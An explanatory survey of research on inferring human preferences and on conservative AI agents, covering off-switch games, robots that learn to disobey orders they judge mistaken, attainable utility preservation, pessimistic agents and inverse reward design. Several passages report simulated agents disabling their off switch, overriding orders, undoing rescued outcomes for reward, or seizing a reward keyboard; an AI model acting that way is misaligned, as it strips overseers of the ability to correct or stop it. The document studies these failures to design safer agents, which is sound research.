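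A version of the office task shows how the update works. A paperclip is again worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose that θ is equally likely to be 0.9, 0.6 or 0.1, that β is 0.4, and that the machine watches the person make one item. If θ is 0.9, a paperclip is worth 0.8 more than a staple, so the person makes a paperclip with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.8/0.4)), or 88 per cent.

| Value of θ | Before | Chance of making a paperclip | After seeing a paperclip | After seeing a staple |
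|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 88% | 54% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 62% | 38% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 12% | 7% | 64% |

A machine that assumed the person was perfectly rational would become certain that θ was 0.1 after seeing them make a staple. If the person then made a paperclip, the machine would have no candidate value of θ left. The noisy model never rules out any value completely, so a machine using it can recover from a person's mistake. If the person made two paperclips after the staple, the probability that θ is 0.1 would fall from 64 per cent to 5 per cent.

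### Corrections, comparisons and shutdowns

Most behaviour is less clear-cut than a choice between two objects. Jeon and colleagues argue that a machine can still treat much of it as a noisily rational choice if its designers specify what else the person could have done and what each option would have meant for the machine's own behaviour.

| Behaviour | What the person could have done | What the machine compares |
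|---|---|---|
| Comparing two plans | Picked either plan | The two plans |
| Demonstrating a task | Shown any other way of doing it | All the ways of doing it |
| Pushing a robot's arm | Pushed it by any other amount | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit each push |
| Switching the robot off | Pressed the switch or done nothing | Staying put and carrying on |
| Leaving a room in some state | Left it in any other state | What people would have had to do to produce each state |

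The last row covers evidence that people give unintentionally. If a carpet is spotless although it lies on the shortest route across a room, people have probably been walking around it, and a robot should too. Jeon and colleagues fit spoken instructions, and even a designer's written reward function, into the same scheme. For example, a robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

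Suppose a robot is about to roll across a rug and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its owner would mind. Stopping is worth 2 more than carrying on if the owner minds, and 2 less if not. With β equal to 1, an owner who minds presses the off switch 88 per cent of the time, and one who doesn't mind presses it 12 per cent of the time. If the owner presses it, the robot's estimate of the probability that they mind rises to 65 per cent. The robot can use this new estimate the next time it plans a route.

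If the owner does nothing, the probability falls to about 3 per cent. But that conclusion is sound only if the owner was watching. If they were in the garden, the robot has learned from a choice they never had the chance to make.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. In one example, a shopper can't judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in flashy packaging, and a robot that doesn't realize this concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants. Other errors about the options do less damage, so designers who are unsure what options people had could deliberately err in the safer direction.

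A machine with several kinds of evidence can multiply their likelihoods if the pieces are independent given θ. It can also choose which kind to request. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons later became more useful for settling details. The person's choice of method is also evidence, since someone who hits the off switch has decided that a gentle push wouldn't be enough.

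### When a learner should disobey

An order is evidence of what a person wants even if the machine ignores it. The robot in *Should Robots be Obedient?* never sees a reward, so the person's orders are its only evidence about their preferences. Milli and colleagues compare it with a blindly obedient robot and call the extra reward it earns its autonomy advantage, which it can only have if it sometimes disobeys.

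Their first theorem is that, in every round, the optimal robot does at least as well on average as it would by obeying, because the action the person has just ordered is always among its options.

By the third theorem, this robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. When the person is perfectly rational, the latest order is the best action under every θ that is still possible. If the person makes mistakes, the robot eventually learns θ well enough to recognize them, as long as its prior gave the true θ some probability. A more error-prone person gives the robot more mistakes to correct, so the robot's advantage is eventually larger, but it grows more slowly because the orders are weaker evidence of θ.

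Milli and colleagues simulated this with ten actions per round, each described by ten features. They drew the features and the person's weights on them from a standard normal distribution and set β to 2. To save computation, most of their robots acted on the single θ that made the orders so far most likely, instead of calculating a full posterior. These robots obeyed nearly every order at first. As they learned, they obeyed less and obtained more reward, until they followed only the orders that were right.

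This simpler robot is also less sensitive to errors in β. If its designers get β wrong, its estimate of θ is scaled up or down, but its ranking of actions stays the same. The optimal robot's ranking can change, because β determines how much weight it gives to orders compared with its prior.

Being wrong about what people might care about is more serious. Suppose someone tells a delivery robot to take the long corridor because a baby is asleep beside the short one. If the robot's features include distance but not noise, it treats the order as a mistake and takes the short corridor. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could get less reward than a blindly obedient robot.

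Robots with unnecessary features on their list were more obedient than robots with the correct list, because the extra features gave them more ways to make sense of an order. They still outperformed blindly obedient robots, and their advantage eventually reached the maximum, since with enough orders they learned that the extra features didn't matter. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few.

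They also suggest a way for a robot to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had learned θ from that order alone. With the right features, it nearly always would have. If it often would not have, it keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary learner when features were missing and just as well when they weren't. But the check only detects orders that no candidate θ could explain. An order to take the long corridor would pass if, say, the corridor's floor were smoother and the robot had a feature for smoothness.

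### Wishes and mistakes

So far the designers have supplied the human model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a machine can't learn this model from behaviour as well as what people want, so it can't work out for itself which choices were mistakes.

They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's wishes into behaviour, including all their biases. They assume that the machine already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation has nothing to add. Even then, for any reward function at all, there is a planner that would produce exactly this behaviour. If someone always makes paperclips, for example, there are at least three explanations:

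- They want paperclips and choose well.
- They want staples and always choose the worse option.
- They want nothing in particular and make paperclips whatever the result.

Each observation is equally probable under all three explanations, so Bayes' rule can't separate them. If the machine's prior makes the first explanation 99 times as likely as the second, it will still be exactly 99 times as likely after a million paperclips.

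Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that this doesn't help. Reversing both a person's wishes and their planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The third is simpler than any realistic account of a human being, because it only has to describe the behaviour, while a realistic account must also divide that behaviour into wishes and biases. The argument isn't fully formal, since a program's length depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the true account was the shortest.

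Designers therefore have to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which no observation can supply. People seem to share many of these, because they often agree about who is behaving irrationally. The noisily rational model is one such assumption. It excludes the person who reliably does the opposite of what they want, which seems safe, but it handles repeated mistakes badly. If someone buys cigarettes every day while wishing they could stop, each packet counts under the model as more evidence that they want to smoke.

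Experimental psychologists face the same problem. As the AI researcher Lawrence Chan points out in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, they get round it by studying situations where they can assume they know either the preferences or the biases. For instance, they may assume that students in an experiment want to earn as many dollars as possible. An assistant in someone's home usually can't make assumptions like that.

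### How accurate the human model has to be

Any model of human behaviour will be somewhat wrong, so a lot depends on whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred objective. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model could infer a worse objective than a designer would have written by hand.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the effect of people's irrationality with the effect of misunderstanding it. In its simulations, a robot that knew how a person was irrational could sometimes learn more from them than from a rational person. Treating everybody as noisily rational impaired the robot's learning far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see far enough ahead to notice a more distant one. The robot assumes the person is noisily rational and concludes that the distant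 reward can't be much better.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They do prove that, when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small difference between a person's behaviour and the machine's model of it can lead the machine to infer a badly wrong θ. But the proof constructs a person who departs from the model only at the exact actions the machine observed, and they think such a person is unlikely to exist.

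Their second theorem shows that, on average, the squared error in the inferred θ is at most a constant times the gap between the model and the person's real behaviour. This requires people to respond to rewards in a regular way. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must never switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but many natural biases seem to satisfy it.

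Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted or thought they had more control than they did, and then with ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed too early. The machine had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. Its error shrank as the researchers changed its model of the players from a near-perfect pilot towards an imitation of the real ones, and there was no sign that a small flaw in the model caused a huge mistake.

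Two papers by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate of Oxford University are much less reassuring. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the noisily rational model is robust to a wrong β, while a model of perfectly optimal people is not robust to any error. None of the standard models is robust to a mistake about how much people discount the future or how actions affect the world. Skalse and Abate expected at the time that a nearly correct discount rate would still give nearly correct results, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that however small the error in the discount rate, the inferred reward function can be almost unrelated to the true one.

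Suppose, for example, that a candidate reward function gives a reward of 950 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For someone who discounts each step by 5 per cent, the penalty is equivalent to 950 on entry, so it cancels the reward and the room has no effect on their behaviour. For someone who discounts by 6 per cent, the penalty is equivalent to 940, so the room has a net value of 10, which might outweigh everything else they care about. Scaling up the reward and penalty can make this difference arbitrarily large. A machine that is slightly wrong about a person's discount rate can therefore mistake a strong attraction for indifference, or the reverse.

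Skalse and Abate also criticize how Hong and colleagues measure error. A reward function with very small values and its exact negative are close together by that measure, yet they rank all plans in opposite orders.

The two groups' results are compatible, I think it is fair to say of the mathematics, because they allow the machine different hypothesis spaces.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the only unknown was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the candidates could not include anything like the strange room. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function. They agree that a narrower set might avoid the problem, but it would have to include what people really want, and the robots with missing features show what happens when it doesn't. If designers widen the set to avoid leaving something out, small errors in the human model can do more harm.

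Some recent work tries to improve the model of human behaviour instead. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between pairs of answers and developers infer a reward function from the choices by assuming that people are noisily rational. They normally use the same value of the rationality parameter β for every choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β, so that choices which probably reflect a bias count for less. This can only help with biases that developers can detect.

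### People who are still finding out what they like

Even models that treat people as noisily rational assume they know what each option is worth to them, but someone who has never tasted durian doesn't know how much they would like it. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that helps such a person. In each round, the person suggests one of several options, and the robot picks that option or another. The person then experiences the result, which the robot never sees.

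If the person already knew their own tastes and only occasionally suggested the wrong option, the robot could pick whatever they had suggested most often and would make only a limited number of mistakes, however long the game lasted.

The same strategy can fail permanently when the person is still learning what they like. Suppose someone has a reliable usual lunch and tries a new dish that is better on most days but happens to be bad the first time. They go back to their usual lunch, and the robot records that they ask for it most and always serves it from then on, so they never get the second try that would have changed their mind. A robot that accounted for this learning would serve the new dish several more times and then observe what they asked for.

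Chan and colleagues trained robots to help five kinds of simulated learner choose among four options over 50 rounds. Each round gave a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows how much the robot changed the total reward compared with the learner choosing alone.

| How the person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks what has done best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
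| Repeats a choice after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks options in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could turn out to be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, a robot that assumed the person already knew their tastes was worse than no robot. A separate test showed why. For three of the five learners, the robot's posterior after five choices gave the true values of the options less probability density than its prior had, so watching people had made it less accurate. A robot that modelled everyone as the first kind of learner did better, helping all of them except the near-optimal one.

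A person's behaviour can be excellent evidence of what they want even when it is a poor strategy. Someone who switches options after every loss does poorly alone, but the robot can infer from each move exactly whether the last option paid off. With the robot's help, this person lost only 3.5 points compared with always choosing the best option, close to the 3.2 lost by the best unaided learner.

Lawrence Chan, the paper's first author, looked back on it seven years later in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. He still believes its central point, that a robot may stop people from learning if it ignores the fact that they are learning. But he worries that the setting was too simple to be interesting, regrets that it used no data from real people, and says it isn't at all obvious how to build the idea into practical algorithms. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research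 paper, 7 years later*, he adds that assistance games never gained much traction because they were too hard to apply to large models. In *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*, he goes further and calls most of his work on inferring human values from behaviour "basically useless", a criticism of how much the research helped that doesn't affect the theorems.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that even if a person learns to choose well in the long run, that isn't enough to infer their preferences, because their behaviour may reveal little about how they rank the options they reject. The paper obtains guarantees for noisily rational learners, but points out that a perfectly noisily rational person would need to know exactly what every option was worth, which a learner doesn't.

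### What a fixed-objective agent does with the same evidence

An agent with a fixed objective can also use a model of human behaviour. A recommender system that is certain that only clicks matter can get more of them by predicting what people will click on, but nothing people do can make it revise its objective.

In the version of the office task with three values of θ, the matched fixed machine is certain of the average, about 0.53. It makes the mixed batch, worth 50, for everybody. If it sees someone make a staple, it may correctly predict that they will make another, but it still makes the mixed batch. The uncertain machine makes 90 of whichever item it saw. How well that works depends on whether people really choose as its model assumes:

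| How people really choose | Fixed machine | Uncertain machine |
|---|---|---|
| As the model assumes | 50 | 64 |
| At random | 50 | 45 |
| In reverse, favouring what they value less | 50 | 26 |

Being unaffected by errors in the human model helps the fixed machine in the office, where the mixed batch suits everyone fairly well. It helps much less where no such option exists. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, the average weight on every feature is zero, so a matched fixed robot would score all ten actions equally and could do no better than choose at random. In the assistive bandit, a robot that chose at random would lose 15 points on average over the 50 rounds, while the robot with the wrong model of people who switch after a loss lost fewer than 10 on average.

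Both of those uncertain robots could still do worse than one that simply followed people's orders or suggestions. So when an uncertain agent has a poor model of people, it is harder for it to outperform an obedient agent than to outperform one with a fixed objective.

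## Caution without any belief about human preferences

A machine that has no model of people can't be misled by a wrong one. Several safety methods use no such model. They keep the objective that the designers wrote and add conservatism, a built-in preference for actions that have small effects, follow precedent or have permission. If such machines behave as safely as reward-uncertain ones, beliefs about what people want may contribute little to safety.

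The simplest way to make a model cautious is to give it a written rule. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training language models from a written specification, includes a rule for cases where harm might be irreversible. Under this rule, the model should favour cautious actions and accept a lower average result in exchange for less variable outcomes. An expected-reward maximizer would never do this, as the durian buyer's indifference to higher stakes showed. A written rule still leaves the model to judge which actions are cautious, whereas other methods replace that judgement with a formula.

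### Keeping states within reach

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) argue against a flat ban on irreversible actions. An agent crossing a room should walk round a vase, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Their method instead subtracts a penalty for side effects from the task reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

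The relative reachability penalty is based on how much harder each possible state is to reach from the current state of the world than from a baseline state. The penalty is the average of these losses over all states. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it gets a larger penalty. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, gives both the same maximum penalty.

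The choice of baseline can cause problems. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state, their agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it, since eating is irreversible. When they used the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, where it would be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step avoided both problems.

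The exact calculation covers every pair of states, so it is intractable in anything much larger than a gridworld, a toy environment divided into squares.

### Protecting goals chosen at random

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalize the idea from reaching states to achieving goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designers supply the main reward function R and a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. For each auxiliary function, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total reward it could collect by taking action a in state s and then pursuing Rᵢ as well as possible. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the agent calculates:

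PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The penalty adds up how much the action raises or lowers the agent's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal. Dividing by the scale turns this sum into a share of the agent's total ability, so the size of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter. The designers choose λ, the weight of the penalty. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designers' belief about how wrong R might be.

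Take the fixed machine that was certain that clearing the meadow was worth +1, and give it three auxiliary goals with some invented values:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Clear for good | Clear, but able to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow crops | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep wild flowers | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Store water | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total change** | 0 | 12 | 3 |

The scale is 8 + 10 + 2 = 20. If λ is 2, permanently clearing the meadow scores 1 − 2 × 12/20 = −0.2, and clearing a meadow that the machine can restore scores 1 − 2 × 3/20 = 0.7. The machine leaves the first meadow alone and clears the second. It has no beliefs about people, yet it makes the same initial choices as a reward-uncertain machine that expected to learn what people wanted.

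The auxiliary goals also don't have to resemble anything people want. The experiments used 30 auxiliary functions by default, each of which gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, each designed to reveal one kind of bad behaviour, and averaged the learning agent's performance over 50 trials. The agent received a main reward of 1 for finishing the task. The experimenters also deducted 2 for the side effect, but the agent did not observe that deduction.

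| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, model-free | AUP, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedging a crate in a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off switch | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then letting it break | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

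(Relative reachability's two failures probably reflect details of the version tested. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass everything with AUP's baseline and a penalty on gains as well as losses.)

Five random goals were enough in the crate test because a crate stuck in a corner interferes with every goal that would be easier to achieve with the crate somewhere else. If each goal were affected by different things, the designers would need a huge number of goals before one happened to involve the crate. Random goals contain no information about which outcomes people prefer, but designers can use them to identify actions that close off many outcomes at once.

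This gives AUP one advantage over a reward-uncertain agent with a poor hypothesis space. If all of the reward-uncertain agent's candidate objectives ignore the colour of the sky, it has no reason to ask about it. An AUP agent whose auxiliary goals assign random values to everything its cameras can detect will be penalised for turning the sky orange, because doing so changes its ability to achieve many of those goals, even if nobody thought of the sky in advance.

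### Why the off switch needs planning

The model-free version of AUP, which learns by trial and error without a model of its world, disables its off switch. Suppose one auxiliary goal gives the agent a reward of 1 for every step it remains on. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.996, so each step's reward counts for 0.4 per cent less than the one before. Staying on for ever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Since shutdown would end this reward, disabling the switch ought to carry a penalty of roughly that size.

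Q(s, ∅) measures how well the agent can achieve the auxiliary goal if it does nothing for one step and then pursues that goal as well as it can. In the test, the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If the auxiliary goal is to stay on, the agent can do nothing now and disable the switch at the next step, which is worth 249, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1.

The planning version has a perfect model of its world and compares longer futures. It predicts what would happen up to the ninth step if it disabled the switch and then did nothing, and what would happen if it did nothing throughout. It is switched off only in the second future, so the difference between the two is large. It therefore leaves the switch alone and accepts shutdown without finishing its task.

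The penalty also has to count gains. Compared with being switched off, staying on increases the agent's ability to achieve almost anything, so penalizing only losses would not discourage this. Turner and colleagues' planning agent failed the test when they penalized only losses. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared their agents with a world in which the agent never acted. They warn that penalizing gains can also hinder changes that people would welcome.

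Unlike the agent in the off-switch game, the AUP agent defers to a person without giving any weight to what that person knows. It would let a toddler switch it off as readily as it would let an engineer, because interfering with either would be a large change.

### What the penalty costs

In the gridworlds, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty then equalled the scale, so the reward for success was 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

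*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral thesis, tests AUP in SafeLife, a much larger environment based on the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent has to build or remove patterns of cells. Its side effects are the disturbances it causes to green cells, which don't affect its main reward. The agent has only one auxiliary goal, the output of a network trained to compress its observations into a single number. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

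| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Building patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |

Caution reduced the agent's performance only slightly here, and sometimes not at all, perhaps because the penalty happened to help the agent learn. But the penalty weight λ had to be set carefully, because the agent stopped moving when Turner raised it far enough. Adding more auxiliary goals didn't reliably help. Agents with four or eight did worse than expected, and the thesis doesn't settle why.

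Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, raise λ after each undesirable outcome and lower it after each safe one instead of keeping it fixed. This keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target, but somebody has to notice the bad outcomes, and raising λ after an irreversible first mistake doesn't undo it.

Another limitation of AUP, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes, is that it protects the agent's own future options rather than those of the people it affects. A household robot that read its owner's diary aloud to the neighbours might do great harm while hardly changing what the robot could do next.

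### An agent that plans for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define caution as respect for precedent. Their agent receives a reward signal as it acts and considers a large set of world models. Each model predicts what the agent will see and how much reward it will get. After updating its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the agent:

1. takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 per cent;
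2. finds, for each plan, the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts;
3. follows the plan for which this lowest figure is highest.

An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor, who may be a person. At each step, the agent randomly picks one world model and one guess about how the mentor behaves, according to their probabilities. The mentor chooses the next action if the mentor would do better in that world than the agent would in its worst case, by more than a random margin. The mentor also chooses if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

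Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an unprecedented event. For any event that hasn't happened yet, such as a chemical leak, the agent considers both the true model of the world and a second model that makes identical predictions until the leak, then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence gathered before a leak can distinguish the two, so the second model never loses probability relative to the true one. If β, which sets the agent's pessimism, is high enough, the second model is very likely to remain in the agent's set. Any plan that causes a leak then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or calls the mentor.

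The guarantee requires no list of harms, so the designers don't have to describe the leak or even think of it. But the mentor may still cause it, and the guarantee holds only if the agent's models include the true world and are complex enough to represent the leak.

The required pessimism can be extreme. The proof limits the probability that the agent causes the event to (1 − β)/w, where w is the twin's prior probability. If w is one in a million, a β of 95 per cent guarantees nothing, because the limit is far above 1. Reducing the limit to 1 per cent requires a β of 99.999999 per cent. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would help, because the true model and its twins would both gain probability.

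In the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as its mentor would, and the probability that it calls the mentor falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, a mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and another with reward 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But these performance guarantees hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to reach that performance. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as tractable only when its models are very simple, and offer it as a guide for approximations.

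Under the theorem, the agent has a reason not to disable its off switch if nobody has ever disabled it. The theorem offers less protection against tactics people have used before, such as persuading an operator to wait another hour.

The pessimistic agent is not a pure case of caution with a fixed objective, because its world models can differ on where reward comes from. In an informal discussion, Cohen and Hutter imagine one model in which reward is whatever number someone types at a keyboard, and another in which it depends on the operators' satisfaction. Seizing the keyboard would score well in the first and badly in the second, so a pessimistic agent that considered both plausible would avoid doing so. That looks much like uncertainty about the objective. But the agent's mathematics doesn't require a model of human preferences, and the theorem about precedent doesn't use one.

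### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. waiting for a person's approval before acting;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. having a low impact, measured by a version of AUP that allows for incomplete information;
5. doing the task.

The design is lexicographic, so a lower item matters only when the higher ones are tied. Nayebi achieves this by taking a weighted sum of the scores, with weights that are far enough apart. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the weights are 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1. Waiting scores +1 on the first item and acting without approval scores −1, a weighted difference of 2 × 43 = 86. Acting can't gain the agent anything on the second item, because waiting leaves the switch working. It could gain at most 44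 on truthfulness, 21 on impact and 20 on the task, or 85 in total, so the agent always waits.

It does so whatever it believes about the action and however unreliable the person is. The hotel assistant with favourable market research booked without asking. With Nayebi's ranking, it would wait. Waiting leaves its customers slightly worse off on average if the research is right, but protects them if the research is badly wrong. Widening the assistant's prior also made it wait, but the ranking does this without changing the assistant's beliefs.

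The loss from waiting grows as people become less reliable. If half the customers' answers were wrong, waiting would be worth only 20, compared with 40 for booking at once, but the assistant would still wait. It would also ask before every action, because the first score outweighs any time it could save people. Nayebi proves that the agent leaves people no worse off on average than shutdown would, but only if the person is vigilant, in Carey and Everitt's sense, and shutdown does no harm on average. If the supervisor approved everything, the agent would wait for approval and then take whichever action had the highest task score.

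Nayebi extends the result to agents that act over many rounds and have only learned approximations of the five scores, but this extension is much weaker. One of its assumptions is that the safety margin on the fourth score exceeds 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights, where γ is the discount factor. The margin is at most the fourth score's weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so the assumption can hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent gives little weight to anything beyond the current round. The guarantee of benefit over many rounds is weaker still, because it is vacuous unless every safe round yields the most that any round can.

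Nayebi argues that the remaining difficulty is ordinary machine learning, because designers could estimate each score with existing tools. But Nayebi acknowledges that the tests for honesty and low impact work for chats and would need richer data for agents that use tools for hours.

### Which behaviours caution reproduces

| Method | Asks | Accepts correction | Avoids what it can't undo | Treats behaviour as evidence of what people want | Main cost |
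|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | No | In some versions | Yes | No | Exact version works only in tiny worlds |
| AUP | No | Yes, if it plans ahead | Yes | No | May abandon the task if λ is too high |
| Pessimistic agent | Asks the mentor to act, ever more rarely | Only where resisting would be unprecedented | Yes, if unprecedented | No, only of what the mentor would do | No practical algorithm |
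| Nayebi's ranking | Asks permission every time | Yes | Yes, unless a person approves | No | Needs constant, vigilant supervision |

Caution works best for avoiding irreversible harm, fairly well for accepting correction, and worst when the machine has to learn what people want. An AUP agent gains nothing by asking them, because no answer could change its reward function. Nayebi's assistant does ask, but it learns nothing about Alice's preferences from a refusal and its task score stays the same, so it could propose the same hotel again the next day.

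Training a model to behave well in other ways doesn't necessarily teach it to ask clarifying questions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports on small language-model agents that use software tools. None of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when a request left this unclear.

Designers can still do the learning themselves, and AUP was originally meant to keep the world in a state where a corrected objective would still be worth pursuing. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes an assistance game in which the person reveals the true objective only after a delay. The best agent in that game balances the average reward now against option value, its ability to pursue many possible objectives later. AUP resembles this solution, but Turner doesn't derive it from the game. When he scored agents as though they learned their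 true objective after ten steps, AUP beat an agent without a penalty on 780 of 1,000 random objectives in the crate world, but on only 493 in the world with the pedestrian.

In the meadow example with the original numbers, the AUP machine with λ = 2 leaves every meadow alone and averages 0, while the uncertain machine waits a season and averages 4. The AUP machine also averages 4 if the designers spend that season finding out what each community wants and then correct its objective. Without the penalty, it would have cleared every meadow before they could correct it.

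## Whether the caution or the uncertainty produces the safety

The AUP machine protected the meadow without any beliefs about people. This suggests a rival explanation of why reward-uncertain agents behave safely. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. Reward-uncertain agents behave safely when their designers also make them cautious.
2. Cautious agents behave safely even if they are certain of their objective.
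3. Reward-uncertain agents stop behaving safely when their designers remove the caution.
4. So the caution produces the safety, and the uncertainty adds nothing.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave their robot both uncertainty and caution, and they explain in an appendix why uncertainty alone would not have been enough.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

In their main example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target. The engineer expects only dirt and grass, and writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalizes grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward function gives an arbitrary value, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

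Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants. The robot knows the training environment for which the engineer wrote it, and assumes that engineers tend to write rewards that work well there:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true value of the robot's behavior in training under the written reward. β is the robot's estimate of how good the engineer is at writing rewards.

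Suppose the engineer could choose between two rewards. In training, one makes the robot drive round a patch of grass, which takes an extra step worth −1. The other makes it drive straight across, which is worth −2 if the engineer dislikes that and 0 if not. If β is 2, an engineer who dislikes it would write the grass-avoiding reward 88 per cent of the time, and one who doesn't mind would write it 12 per cent of the time. A robot that initially thought both equally likely and received the grass-avoiding reward would become 88 per cent sure that the engineer dislikes it driving on grass.

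The robot can't learn about lava this way, because the training environment has none. An engineer who dreads lava is just as likely to write either reward as one who doesn't care about it. The robot therefore stays as unsure about lava as before.

The exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for every reward the engineer might have written. In one approximation, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as if the engineer had demonstrated it. A higher β is equivalent to more demonstrations.

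### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The researchers compared a robot that took the written reward literally with robots that inferred a posterior from it and planned for the worst case. For each, they measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

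In the easier tests, the robot's features identified each terrain directly. One of these tests gave the robot two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test maps, lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. The literal robot could head for the lava if the lava was closer than the target. The uncertain robot couldn't tell which sensor's readings the engineer had meant to reward, so it went to the target that registered as the target on both.

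In the harder tests, the robot had no feature for lava. It saw each square as 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The engineer either fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of the familiar terrains or trained a classifier to recognize those terrains and rewarded its output. The uncertain robots still avoided lava better than the literal one, because many reward functions that fitted the training behaviour happened to penalize the numbers that lava produced. All the robots did worse with the classifier, which had a good chance of mistaking at least one lava square for the target.

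This is encouraging because nobody had to anticipate lava. But the method works only if the robot's candidate reward functions include one close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their simple reward functions probably couldn't represent what the engineer wanted if the robot saw each terrain only as a colour code.

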